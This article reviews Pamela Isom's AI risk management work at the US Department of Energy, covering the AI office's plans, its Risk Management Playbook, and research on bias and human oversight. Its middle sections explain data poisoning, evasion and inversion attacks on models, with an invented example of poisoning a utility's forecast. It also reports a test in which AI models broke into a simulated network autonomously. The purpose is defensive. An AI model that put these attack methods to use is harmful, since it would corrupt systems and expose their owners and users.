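# Pamela Isom on AI risk management, at the US Department of Energy and afterwards

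## Pamela Isom and the Department of Energy's AI office

Pamela Isom is a technology executive who directed the US Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office (AITO) in 2021 and 2022. She specializes in AI risk management, which involves working out how an AI system might fail, mislead its users or be compromised by an attacker, and deciding what to do about it, both before and after the system goes into use. Under her, AITO produced the AI Risk Management Playbook (the Playbook), one of the first catalogues of AI risks and remedies from a federal agency. She has since run a consulting firm and hosted a podcast on the same questions. Her government work is of interest chiefly because she was trying to manage AI risk across a large department before the federal government had settled how agencies should do it.

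Before joining the government, Isom was a cloud strategy leader at Dell Technologies and a technology architect at IBM, according to MeriTalk, a news site on federal technology. Her official Department of Energy biography states that she joined the US Patent and Trademark Office in 2015 and led the development of its patent and trademark software. She became a deputy chief information officer at Energy in July 2018, acting director of AITO in April 2021 and permanent director that August (Department of Energy, *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director*, 2021). She stepped down on 9 September 2022, with no successor yet announced. A later profile dates her directorship from 2018 to 2022, apparently combining her two Energy posts. The biography also credits her with patents and several federal technology awards, but the department was describing its own executive, and independent assessments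 of her work are scarce.

### What the office was for

The department set up AITO in September 2019, Isom said in a 2022 interview with The Business of Government, a magazine from an IBM research centre. The way the department works helps explain why it wanted an AI office. It has 17 national laboratories, and its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) traces its sponsorship of AI-related research back to the 1960s. Headquarters does little of this work itself. More than 90 percent of the annual budget goes out in contracts, including those to run the laboratories, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). An official in Washington would have struggled to find out what AI the department was paying for. As late as January 2024, Helena Fu, by then the department's chief AI officer, acknowledged in The Hill's *Managing emerging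 technology at the Energy Department* that it was hard to say how many AI research projects there were.

AITO was supposed to help with that. It reviewed the department's AI investments, looked for gaps, advised the program offices and sought outside partners. Isom did not describe it as having the power to stop a project.

The office advised on rules that were new. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, set nine principles for trustworthy AI in federal agencies, including that it be accurate, secure, transparent and accountable. The order also required agencies to inventory their AI uses and to correct or retire any that broke the principles. But it provided few practical methods for doing so. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that there was still no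 government-wide guidance on acquiring and using AI.

The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST framework) partly filled the gap. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST issued the first final version in January 2023, four months after Isom left, so AITO wrote its own guidance while NIST was still preparing the framework. NIST was one of the bodies that worked with AITO on the Playbook.

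### The 2021 program plan

Isom signed AITO's program plan, the Department of Energy's *FY21/22 Program Plan and FY23 Forecast* (2021), on 6 July 2021, while she was still acting director. It covered that month to the end of September 2022, three weeks after she left. Under the plan, the department was to become the government's lead agency in the civilian use of AI, and the forecast for fiscal 2023 describes it as already in that position.

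Five goals supported this ambition. The first, "Responsible and Trustworthy AI/ML", had the most specific commitments. AITO would improve the AI Exchange, its database of the department's AI projects and investments. It would also publish the Playbook for Energy and other agencies, run challenges to draw attention to trustworthy AI, and publish guidelines for protecting conversational AI (chatbots and voice assistants) from adversarial attack. The second goal was a department-wide AI strategy, which would start with an inventory of current and planned investments and end with a roadmap that included pilot projects. The other three goals were a council of officials from across the department, a framework for partnerships at home and with allies such as the G7 countries, and a training programme for leaders and practitioners.

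Most of this is portfolio management and promotion. Risk comes under the first goal, and the vision statement at the head of the plan is about acceleration and does not mention trustworthiness. In an interview with The Business of Government a year later, Isom described the mission as accelerating the adoption of "responsible and trustworthy AI" and said she liked to emphasise those two adjectives. This small change in wording fits how she then described the office's work.

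Isom divided AITO into three parts. The portfolio and program optimization team reviewed the department's AI investments, ran workshops on trustworthy AI and built toolkits for reducing risk. The strategy and partnership team handled outside relations, drafted the department-wide strategy and administered the council. Leadership and administration looked after staff and tried to measure what the office was achieving. The portfolio team had also just convened a Responsible and Trustworthy AI Task Force, with members from across the department. One of its jobs was to consider how the department could set up standing teams for independent verification and validation, where people who did not build a system check that it works as it should. Isom said she wanted more staff with these skills than the department had.

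At least part of the plan was carried out. The council was formed in April 2022, and the Playbook was also published. The plan lists "DOE AI Executive Training" among the accomplishments of fiscal 2021, but gives no figures on who took it or what they learned. The evidence on conversational AI is weaker, because the same list includes a "Conversational AI Risk Mitigation Analysis" rather than published guidelines. The strategy was unfinished in 2022, when Isom still called it a key priority. The department-wide strategy now in force is dated October 2025, three years after her departure and under a different administration, and its list of the departmental elements working on AI omits AITO.

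The inventory is the only deliverable that outsiders have examined. The plan promised an inventory of AI investments, but the order required a list of AI uses, and GAO audited the uses. MeriTalk, citing the audit, reported that Energy listed 117 uses for fiscal 2022, third among civilian agencies behind NASA (390) and the Department of Commerce (285). The count is a poor measure of leadership (Isom herself described AITO as "more focused on impact than inventory"), but it gives little support to the forecast that Energy would be in front by 2023.

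GAO found that only five of the twenty agencies with AI uses had given full information on each one, and Energy was among the fifteen that it told to correct their lists. The gaps arose while Isom was director, since her tenure covered almost all of fiscal 2022, but the audit does not establish whether AITO or the chief information officer's staff was at fault. Energy received one recommendation, while the Department of the Interior received three. Energy accepted the recommendation and promised to carry it out by the end of 2024. The department's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* lists it as closed since December 2024, but also shows that GAO still considered it open on 1 October 2025.

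### The AI Advancement Council

The council had the best claim to authority of any part of the Department of Energy plan. Isom's 2021 design called for members from every part of the department with a stake in AI, each able to make decisions for their program office. They would act as "AI translators" between technical and business staff and deal with the White House's AI committees. The department set up the council in April 2022 as the AI Advancement Council, and Isom led it. She expected it to take stock of the department's AI, decide or recommend what to do with it, and build risk management into those decisions.

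Press accounts gave the council a wider role. MeriTalk reported that it would coordinate the funding and development of algorithms and also hold other federal agencies accountable for how they used them. The claim about other agencies is doubtful, because a committee inside one department has no obvious authority over another department's software, and there is no hint of any in Isom's plan or her interview. The department's 2024 compliance plan also described a body whose remit was the department itself.

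By October 2025 the council's name was no longer in use. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) describes an "AI Governance Board" as the principal forum for coordinating AI across the department, in words close to those the 2024 plan used for the council. The council was most likely renamed, but the 2025 plan mentions neither the council nor AITO, so it does not confirm this. The deputy secretary chairs the board, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. All members must be federal employees. Laboratory staff and contractors, who do most of the department's AI work, may offer individual advice but may not take part in the board's decisions. The board has to meet only once a year.

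### The office after Isom

Coordination soon passed to another office. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed Energy to establish an office to coordinate AI and other critical technologies across its programs and laboratories, and the department launched its Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies that December, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024). Fu, its director, told The Hill that the office would do no research of its own and would concentrate on "setting a vision and coordinating across the department". That description would also have fit AITO under Isom two years earlier. The new office also covered quantum computing, semiconductors and biotechnology, and its director was also chief AI officer.

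AITO, or at least its web page, still existed in November 2025. A copy of the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* page from that month gives the mission as establishing a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". The lab would pool data from the 17 laboratories, use it to train open-source foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), explore automated "self-driving" laboratories and collaborate with leading AI companies. The page names four staff, including the chief technology officer, Ritankar Das, who had founded a group of AI companies. It does not mention risk management. The page is limited evidence because it was plainly unfinished, with contact details for "The Office of Placeholder", but it shows clearly enough what the new staff thought the office was for.

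That same month the department reorganised. According to the Department of Energy's *Briefing on DOE Realignment* (2025), the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, and a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum joined it under Darío Gil, the under secretary for science. The briefing's text does not mention AITO. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization*, reported the same changes from the new organisation chart. It was less clear which office inherited which duties. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that the AI and quantum office might absorb some of the work on emerging technologies, and the department did not answer when asked. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described the new office's task as leading and coordinating the department's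 development of supercomputers and AI.

The Department of Energy's *Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for an office that received no appropriation in the two preceding years. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the money would come out of the Office of Science, and the House spending bill left the new office unfunded. Much of the department's AI effort now goes into the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up scientific research with AI, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and Gil directs. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Gil had been pressing Congress for more money for months. Gil also rejected reports that his office had diverted research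 funds to the programme, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### What the inspector general found

The department continued to manage AI risk after the topic was removed from AITO's web page. Under the 2025 Department of Energy compliance plan, a High-Impact AI Working Group has written a checklist for deciding whether a use of AI is "high-impact". The staff responsible for a system report it, either in the annual inventory or during the year, and the group then confirms that they have put a minimum set of safeguards in place. If the staff cannot do so, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use. The procedure's weak point is that it relies largely on staff to report their own systems. The plan refers to NIST's publications for guidance and does not mention the department's own Playbook.

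The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024), its most detailed look at AI governance, covered only the department's intelligence office. It tested the office against 13 requirements in a 2022 law and found that it had met one. Eleven of the other 12 depended on action by the Director of National Intelligence. The office itself was responsible for the last, a report to Congress on its adoption of AI, which was due in June 2023 and had still not been sent. The auditors also found no work under way on internal AI policies.

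A year later the DOE Office of Inspector General listed AI among the department's main management challenges. In December 2025 it advised that Energy "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for new technologies, and pointed to the need for a shared data catalogue and common data standards. Some of this was already out of date, because it said officials were still developing an AI strategy and compliance plan, and both documents are dated October 2025. The point about data is better supported, since the compliance plan also describes the department's data as fragmented and uneven in quality. Isom's strategy was meant to begin in 2021 with an inventory of what the department had.

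According to the same review, there were more than 3,500 departures in 2025 from a federal workforce of 15,705, which is unlikely to help a system that depends on staff to come forward. Oversight may also weaken. In its fiscal 2027 budget papers, the Department of Energy lists its "new and expanding" AI program among the high-risk areas for the inspector general to watch, but proposes cutting the inspector general's base budget to $77.4 million.

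## What Isom says makes AI trustworthy, and how it can be attacked

At an online event in February 2022, Isom said that AI has no awareness of itself and can tell right from wrong only where people have labeled its data that way. She concluded that the "only moral compass" is the developer's, according to MeriTalk's *DoE Training Policies Prioritize Moral Compass in AI Work*. In her April interview with The Business of Government, the standard comes from "interdisciplinary teams and data" as well as the developer. This difference is weak evidence that her view changed, because the magazine edited the interview and supplemented it with other research. Some of its sentences also match MeriTalk's earlier paraphrases almost word for word.

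She said ethical AI should deliver equality, fairness, justice, safety and integrity, but did not define these or explain what to do when they conflict. She defended them partly on practical grounds, arguing that unethical AI would erode public trust and slow adoption, so an office whose mission was to speed up adoption had its own reason to care about ethics.

Her point about labels applies to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples marked with the correct answer, such as photographs of transformers labelled "faulty" or "sound". Those labels are the model's only standard. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn mostly from ordinary text without such labels, and developers then train them further to behave as intended. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a document that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models,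 which mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Developers can therefore give a system a standard without using labels. Her conclusion about responsibility still holds, because Anthropic chose the reasons just as another developer might choose the labels.

### Unrepresentative data and energy fairness

If the standard comes partly from data, the choice of data becomes an ethical matter. Isom told a government AI conference in October 2021 that her staff could have "tons and tons of data, but it might not be representative", as Desmond reported in *Advance Trustworthy AI and ML, and Identify Best Practices for Scaling AI*. A larger sample reduces random error, but if the collection method leaves out a group of people, collecting more data in the same way will still leave them out.

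Her test case was energy, where she wanted AI to make distribution fairer and feared that it would widen existing gaps. She gave little detail, but researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), one of the department's laboratories, had worked out what could go wrong, and AITO co-hosted their March 2022 workshop. Van Zandt (2022), in *Building Trust in AI To Ensure Equitable Solutions*, gives the example of smart thermostats. Developers use thermostat data to build AI that manages the load on the grid and cuts costs. If the data comes mainly from wealthy suburban households with nine-to-five jobs, those households may get most of the benefit. People who live in older homes and hold several jobs are less likely to own the device, though they may need the technology more because their energy use varies more over the day.

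Better data would solve only part of the problem. Anjuli Jain Figueroa, a policy fellow at the department, told the workshop that personalised electricity pricing could take advantage of a customer's need or desperation. Excellent data on poor households would make it easier for a utility to do that. Isom responded to the workshop by saying that principles need "a strong set of practices" behind them and that its results would go into the Playbook. Van Zandt, writing for the laboratory itself, describes discussion and plans but no energy system that changed as a result.

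### Can human reviewers prevent bias?

Isom's main remedy for bias was to involve a diverse group of people, either to check an AI system's outcomes or to take part from the start. She called this "human in the loop" approach one of the best ways to prevent bias, using the term broadly. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) adopts a classification in which a human in the loop can influence every decision the system makes, while a human "on the loop" supervises and steps in when necessary. Neither term covers people who help to design the system. Research on reviewers therefore applies only to her first option, checking outcomes.

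That research gives her claim mixed support, and some of it is discouraging. European Commission researchers ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who received advice from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either one. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a separate hiring study, where people chose evenly across racial groups when they worked alone but picked a race-biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90 percent of the time when it advised them. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention would have done most good, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty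 Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

Two studies of working organisations support Isom's view. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, from April 2023 to July 2025. They measured fairness by whether equally qualified men and women had the same chance of selection. The AI's lists of candidates were the least fair, lists from recruiters' manual searches were fairer, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions before searching for themselves. Recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the AI, though, so the jobs in each group may have differed. The database also hid candidates' names, photographs and gender, which many employers do not do, and Kaya works for Jobindex.

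The other favourable result comes from child protection, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Before they had an algorithm, they were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than about other children. *Better Together?* (2025) reports that staff who used the algorithm produced smaller disparities than staff without it, and smaller ones than the algorithm would have produced alone. The last comparison is an estimate, because the algorithm never made the decisions by itself.

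Courts fall in between. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, but their error rates in predicting who would reoffend did not change significantly. A different study in the review found that some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. The Danish recruiters also went beyond approving or rejecting a list and looked for candidates of their own. Reviewers may help most when they contribute something the model lacks.

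Who the reviewers are also matters. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US public abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the West Point military academy. The experiment did not measure how often people miss a problem because the AI gave no warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the tendency to over-rely on automated output varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

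So "one of the best ways to prevent bias" is too strong as a general rule. These findings largely don't test Isom's more specific claim, that a diverse group of reviewers will notice more, because none of them compares diverse groups with uniform ones.

Her proposal for independent verification and validation teams has better support. The European Commission reported that professionals in the European experiment made less gender-biased choices when the AI was fair, although their own prejudices still had some effect. Correcting the model helped where relying on its users had not. A verification team can find faults in a model before anyone relies on it. It is doubtful that the department had such teams while Isom was there. MeriTalk listed them in February 2022 among protocols already established, but in the April interview Isom said her task force was still going to look at how to institutionalise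 them. She also said the department was developing tools to audit AI systems and certify them as trustworthy.

### How attackers exploit a model

Isom's second reason to distrust a model that performs well on the day it goes into use was that someone may be trying to corrupt it. AITO described this danger in *Cybersecurity Awareness*, a short Department of Energy briefing from October 2021. The briefing defines adversarial AI as "malicious techniques designed to deceive, degrade, or invert machine learning models". It attributes these attacks to inherent limits in the algorithms and to their reliance on data, whereas conventional cyberattacks exploit human errors or omissions in code.

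In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and an attacker looks for mistakes in them. In machine learning, an algorithm works out the rules from examples, using whatever patterns best reproduce the answers in the training data. No finite set of examples settles how the model will treat every possible input, so an attacker can supply misleading examples, or search for inputs on which the learned patterns give a wrong answer, even if every line of code works as intended. The fix is then often new data or retraining, since there may be no faulty line to correct.

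The briefing names several kinds of attack but explains few of them. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples or their labels before or during training, so the model learns something false. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged but alters an input while the model is in use, so that the model processes it incorrectly. A person may not notice the change. In an inversion attack, the attacker questions the model repeatedly and uses its answers to reconstruct information about its training data, which may be confidential.

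AITO distinguished these attacks from conventional ones a little too sharply. Someone who wants to poison a dataset has to get access to it first, and may do so with a stolen password or through an ordinary software flaw. The briefing's own advice also covers conventional security, including where computer chips come from and who has access to a model's outputs.

At a webinar in March 2022, Isom said that models can be "distorted from the original intent" after deployment and their owners may not know, so the department should "stay close" to them, MeriTalk reported. This is good advice because a poisoned model may behave normally on almost everything its owners think to test. It also applies without an attacker, since a model that nobody has tampered with can become less accurate as the world changes and its training data goes out of date. In the interview, she said that monitoring should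 compare a system's performance with what its designers intended and look for harm as well as attacks.

### The five stages of the AI lifecycle

AITO's briefing divides the life of an AI system into five stages and gives a security aim and a few questions for each.

| Stage | Aim | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | Secure the hardware and software | Who made the processors? Where does the firmware come from? Could anyone have compromised these assets? |
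| Data acquisition | Establish a chain of custody for the data | Did the organisation buy the dataset? Who compiled and labelled it? Did they clean and encrypt it? |
| Model development | Secure training and testing | Who trained the model? Could someone subvert the training? Where did the test data come from? |
| Model deployment | Integrate and deploy the model securely | Has the organisation identified and protected its deployed assets? Does it monitor the system for anomalies? |
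| Predictions | Monitor the output | Are the outputs accurate, reliable and unbiased? Who has access to them? Could someone probe the model or invert it? |

An invented example, not taken from Isom or the briefing, shows how the questions can help identify risks. Suppose a utility wants to forecast the next day's electricity demand in each neighbourhood, using weather reports and readings from smart thermostats. At the supply-chain stage, it would trace where its servers, their firmware and any ready-made forecasting software came from. When it acquires data, it would find out how the thermostat company collected the readings and whether anyone could have altered them on the way. An attacker who could alter them might use data poisoning, inserting false low readings for weekday evenings to teach the model to expect too little demand then.

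The question about test data is especially useful during development. If the utility tests the model on readings from the same thermostat company, the test will leave out the same households as the training data did, and the model will look better than it is. Once the model is running, the utility would watch for anomalies, such as a weather feed that suddenly differs from readings at nearby stations, since a false temperature could distort the forecast without any change to the model.

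Unfairness would show up in the last stage, if the utility looks for it. Suppose the forecast is off by 2 percent for the nine-tenths of homes that resemble the training data, and by 12 percent for the rest. The average error would be 3 percent, which may seem acceptable, so the utility would have to check each neighbourhood separately. It would also have to limit who can query the model, because detailed forecasts might reveal when particular households are away.

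In the briefing, the word "unbiased" appears only at this last stage. The questions about data concern custody, but a dataset with a perfect chain of custody can still leave out most renters. Isom's warning about unrepresentative data belongs much earlier in the sequence. The briefing also doesn't include a standard for a good answer or identify who has to give one. At the 2021 conference, Isom gave the example of a project that aimed for 90 percent accuracy and got 80, and she directed its developers to the Playbook for help.

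In the 2022 interview Isom described four areas instead of five: supply chain, data acquisition, deployment and performance monitoring. She no longer listed model development separately, but mentioned it while discussing data, as the point where data and algorithms combine into a model. The shorter list is easier to remember, but it leaves out the questions about who trained the model and where the test data came from. However, it was a summary for an interview, and there is no sign that AITO had withdrawn the longer version.

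### Using AI for cyber defence

Isom also saw AI as a means of defence. In a talk on 18 October 2021, reported by MeriTalk, she said she thought agencies were not using AI enough in cybersecurity and that their adversaries were. She argued that AI could search for suspicious activity continuously and much faster than human teams, and detect things they often miss. She expected it to become a necessary part of "zero trust" security, in which a network does not trust any user or device by default. MeriTalk's report includes no figures for either side's use of AI.

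Attackers now have far more capable tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success across 12 runs, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and the network had no active defenders. The test therefore didn't include the kind of constant monitoring for intruders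 that Isom was recommending.

Such a system might have many attacks to detect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks between September and late November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and their tools were noisy enough to detect easily. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

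Defenders have also made progress, especially in finding flaws before attackers do. In a month-long British exercise, staff from nine government organisations used AI models to search their published code for weaknesses. They found 407 for £13,000 in model usage and fixed all the critical ones, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Some were already known and under control, and the centre does not say how many were new. Experts checked anything that mattered, but the models produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them, so one team had a chain of six AI agents challenge each finding before a person checked the code line by line.

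Isom attributed the imbalance to agencies using AI too little. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a more complex explanation from Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and failure does the attacker little harm. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. Someone has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts, and says safe autonomous defence remains an unsolved problem.

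The use Isom described in 2021 mostly avoids this difficulty. The software flags suspicious activity for a person to investigate, so a false alarm can waste that person's time but does not shut down the network.

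## The AI Risk Management Playbook

AITO's Playbook is a searchable catalogue of things that can go wrong in an AI project. Each entry names a problem, explains it briefly and lists ways to prevent it or limit the damage. The Playbook covers many of the problems Isom raised in her talks, from unrepresentative data to models that go wrong after deployment, but in much more detail.

In AITO's program plan, the Department of Energy (2021) counted the Playbook among its accomplishments for fiscal 2021. Only department staff could use it then. In October 2021, MeriTalk reported that the department was working with the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy on a version for other agencies. In March 2022, Isom said in a webinar that the Playbook "isn't ready for public consumption yet" and would come out in fiscal 2023, which began on 1 October 2022. She named the National AI Initiatives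 Office, NIST, the Department of Defense and NASA among her partners, according to MeriTalk.

AITO released the playbook ahead of that schedule. Cooper (2022), in *DOE Unveils Playbook for Building Risk Management Into AI Use, Development*, reported that the department announced the public version on 15 August 2022, more than six weeks before the fiscal year began and less than four weeks before Isom left. Her departure may explain the early release, but this is a guess. Isom said AITO was planning another release and would hold town halls to collect comments from the public and other agencies.

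Isom also said that the Playbook should complement "existing playbooks and frameworks and not replace them". A few already existed, including the Trustworthy AI Playbook that the Department of Health and Human Services published in September 2021. Three days after Energy's release, NIST issued the second draft of its framework with a similarly named companion, the AI RMF Playbook, which GovWin's *NIST Issues Second Draft of the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) describes as a set of suggested actions and references. Isom had said in March that NIST would be "integrating aspects of the playbook" into its own work, but it is unclear which aspects NIST used, if any.

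### How a project team would use it

A user starts by narrowing the list of risks. The Department of Energy's October 2021 briefing describes a keyword search and filters for lifecycle stage, assets, project role and trustworthy AI principle. Isom also mentioned a filter for risk type. A data scientist about to train a model might choose the model development stage and the principle "accurate, reliable, and effective". The user then reads the definition of each risk that comes up, decides whether it applies and picks from the mitigations. Isom told The Business of Government that her approach was to prevent as much as possible first, so a team would ideally do this before building anything.

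The fullest public text of the Playbook is probably Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Scientific Artifacts*, a web page that lists 112 risks. The page does not name its source, but it is most likely a copy of the Playbook or of an earlier version, because it cites the department's privacy order and refers to "the AIRMP". The public release had 138 risks, while Isom had spoken of "100+" in 2021. Six of the 112 repeat earlier entries. The first 80 concern the model and its data, roughly in the order of a project, from defining the business problem to monitoring the finished system. The rest cover software, infrastructure and the workforce.

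Some of the playbook's advice is specific enough to act on. Under "Fallback Procedures Risks", the playbook recommends that a team use "real-time circuit breakers to set up performance boundaries for the model" and choose an older model in advance to take over if the new one crosses them. A utility that forecasts electricity demand could set a limit on forecasting errors and return to last year's method whenever the new model's errors exceeded it.

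Many entries are vaguer. About 40 of them advise the team to "define and include" some standard in its model risk management, usually without specifying the standard. Banks developed model risk management to check the models behind their lending and trading, and the text seems to draw heavily on banking. It mentions market downturns, mergers and "reject inference", a credit-scoring technique for estimating how rejected loan applicants would have behaved. Few entries are specific to the Department of Energy. One exception is a warning that when a national laboratory acquires outside data, the government also needs to secure the right to use it.

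Some of the advice is wrong or incomplete. The entry on data privacy recommends synthetic data, calling it "fully anonymous and thus exempt from" European and Californian privacy law. But a model that generates synthetic records can reproduce details of real people from its training data, so the records are not necessarily anonymous. According to the entry on adversarial attacks, models that reveal more about their training data are more resistant to data poisoning. If so, protecting a model against poisoning might make an inversion attack easier, and the entry includes no guidance on which risk to prioritize.

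### Working through Isom's 80 percent example

Desmond reported that Isom said "Something is wrong there" about the project that reached 80 percent accuracy instead of 90. She did not go through the entries that might help, but we can reconstruct from the Oak Ridge copy how a team could use them. Suppose the model sorts electrical transformers into "faulty" and "sound". The figures below are invented, except for Isom's 80 and 90 percent.

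The team could begin by comparing the model's accuracy on its training examples with its accuracy on new ones. If it scores 99 percent on the training examples and 80 percent on the new ones, the likely cause is overfitting, where a model "corresponds too closely to the development data set" and has learned accidental details that don't recur elsewhere. An overfitted model usually needs simplifying or more data. If the scores are 81 and 80 percent, the model may be underfitting, meaning it is too simple to capture the pattern and needs to be more complex.

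The entry "Overfitting and Underfitting" defines both problems well, but its mitigations are to set standards, make developers more aware and keep assessing the model. The practical advice to test on data kept separate from the training set is in another entry, "Missing Cross-Validation Checks", so someone who read only the first might not know how to check for overfitting.

The labels could also be at fault. "Data Labeling Issues" recommends checking a sample of the training labels, and the team should do the same for the test labels. If inspectors mislabelled 12 percent of the transformers in the test set, a model that classified every transformer correctly would still score only 88 percent. The developers could then work for months without reaching 90 percent, unless the model learned to repeat the inspectors' mistakes.

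Ninety percent accuracy may also have been a poor target. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transformers are faulty. A model that labels every transformer sound is 90 percent accurate but finds no faults. Another model catches 80 of the 100 faulty transformers and correctly clears 720 of the 900 sound ones. It is only 80 percent accurate and raises 180 false alarms, but a utility that wants to prevent failures would almost certainly prefer it.

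The relevant entry, "Imbalanced Data Set", warns that unequal classes "can lead to skewed predictions" and recommends balancing them before development. Balancing may help a model learn to recognise faults, but it would not alert the team to the problem with its target. To notice that problem, the team would need "Model Performance Evaluation Risks", which recommends using several measures of performance. The team could then check separately what share of faults the model catches and what share of its alarms are false.

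The Playbook is therefore a useful list of possible causes for someone who already knows how to investigate them. Isom seems to have recognised this. According to MeriTalk, she said the workforce was critical to making the Playbook work and that staff had to understand "every aspect of AI-enabled technology".

### Counting the risks

Stanford Law School's *Prioritizing AI Risk Analysis through DOE’s AI Risk Management Playbook* counts how many of the 138 risks in the public version fall under each "primary principle". The nine principles come from Executive Order 13960.

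| Primary principle | Risks | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, reliable and effective | 46 | 33% |
| Safe, secure and resilient | 25 | 18% |
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | 15 | 11% |
| Accountable | 14 | 10% |
| Purposeful and performance-driven | 11 | 8% |
| Regularly monitored | 8 | 6% |
| Responsible and traceable | 8 | 6% |
| Understandable | 6 | 4% |
| Transparent | 5 | 4% |

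Accuracy and security together account for 71 of the 138 risks, or 51 percent. The Stanford post takes this as a sign of how the department thinks about AI risk and suggests that lawyers could use the counts to set priorities when negotiating AI deals. It also cautions that a principle with few entries is not necessarily less important.

That caution deserves more weight than the suggestion to lawyers. The figures show how many entries AITO wrote, so a rare but catastrophic failure counts the same as a common nuisance. They also depend on how finely AITO divided each subject. In the Oak Ridge copy, poor hand-offs between colleagues appear as three risks, one each for data, modelling and monitoring. A model can be inaccurate in many distinct ways, so accuracy might well have come first even if AITO had cared most about transparency.

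The counts add up to 138, so each risk has only one primary principle. Many could reasonably have more. For example, a model that makes more mistakes about one racial group than another is less accurate for that group and may also be unlawful.

The Playbook leaves its users to judge how serious a risk is. Under the advice in the Oak Ridge entry on issue logs, they give every model a risk tier from 1 to 5, where 5 means shutting the system down. They then assess how serious a problem is and decide whether to accept, reject, transfer or mitigate the risk. A lawyer or developer would learn more about priorities by doing this for one system than by counting the Playbook's entries.

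### How it compares with the NIST framework

The NIST framework is mainly a process in which an organisation decides who is responsible for AI risk (govern), works out what a system is for and whom it could affect (map), assesses the risks (measure) and acts on what it finds (manage). Under NIST's guidance on the manage function, the organisation ranks its risks and decides whether development or deployment "should proceed". NIST also notes that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem.

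This gives a project team an order of work and a point at which someone must decide, but it will not show the team that its model is overfitted. NIST's companion playbook adds suggested actions for each part of the framework, but the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". The playbook is also arranged by the four functions, so a developer with a faulty model would have to work out where to look.

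Energy's Playbook has the opposite strengths. A developer can search for a particular problem and find possible remedies, but the Playbook doesn't set an order of work, rank the risks or require a named person to approve or stop the project at any point. It does have entries on governance. The first one in the Oak Ridge copy advises teams to ask whether AI is "the most effective way to address the problem", and later ones recommend independent audits and an ethics board. But the search filters could easily hide these entries from a developer who looked only at model development.

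Isom was right that NIST's process and the Playbook could complement each other. For the transformer model, a team could use NIST's process to decide whether 80 percent was good enough, who would suffer from the errors and who should approve the system. It could use the Playbook to find out why the figure was 80 and how to improve it.

### Reception and later fate

The Playbook was voluntary guidance, and there are no published figures on how many people used it or examples of projects it changed. There is little evidence of outside interest. Besides the Stanford post, there was a GovExec podcast episode, *Inside the Department of Energy’s AI Risk Management Playbook* (2022), but its guest worked for NetApp, a technology company that sponsored the series.

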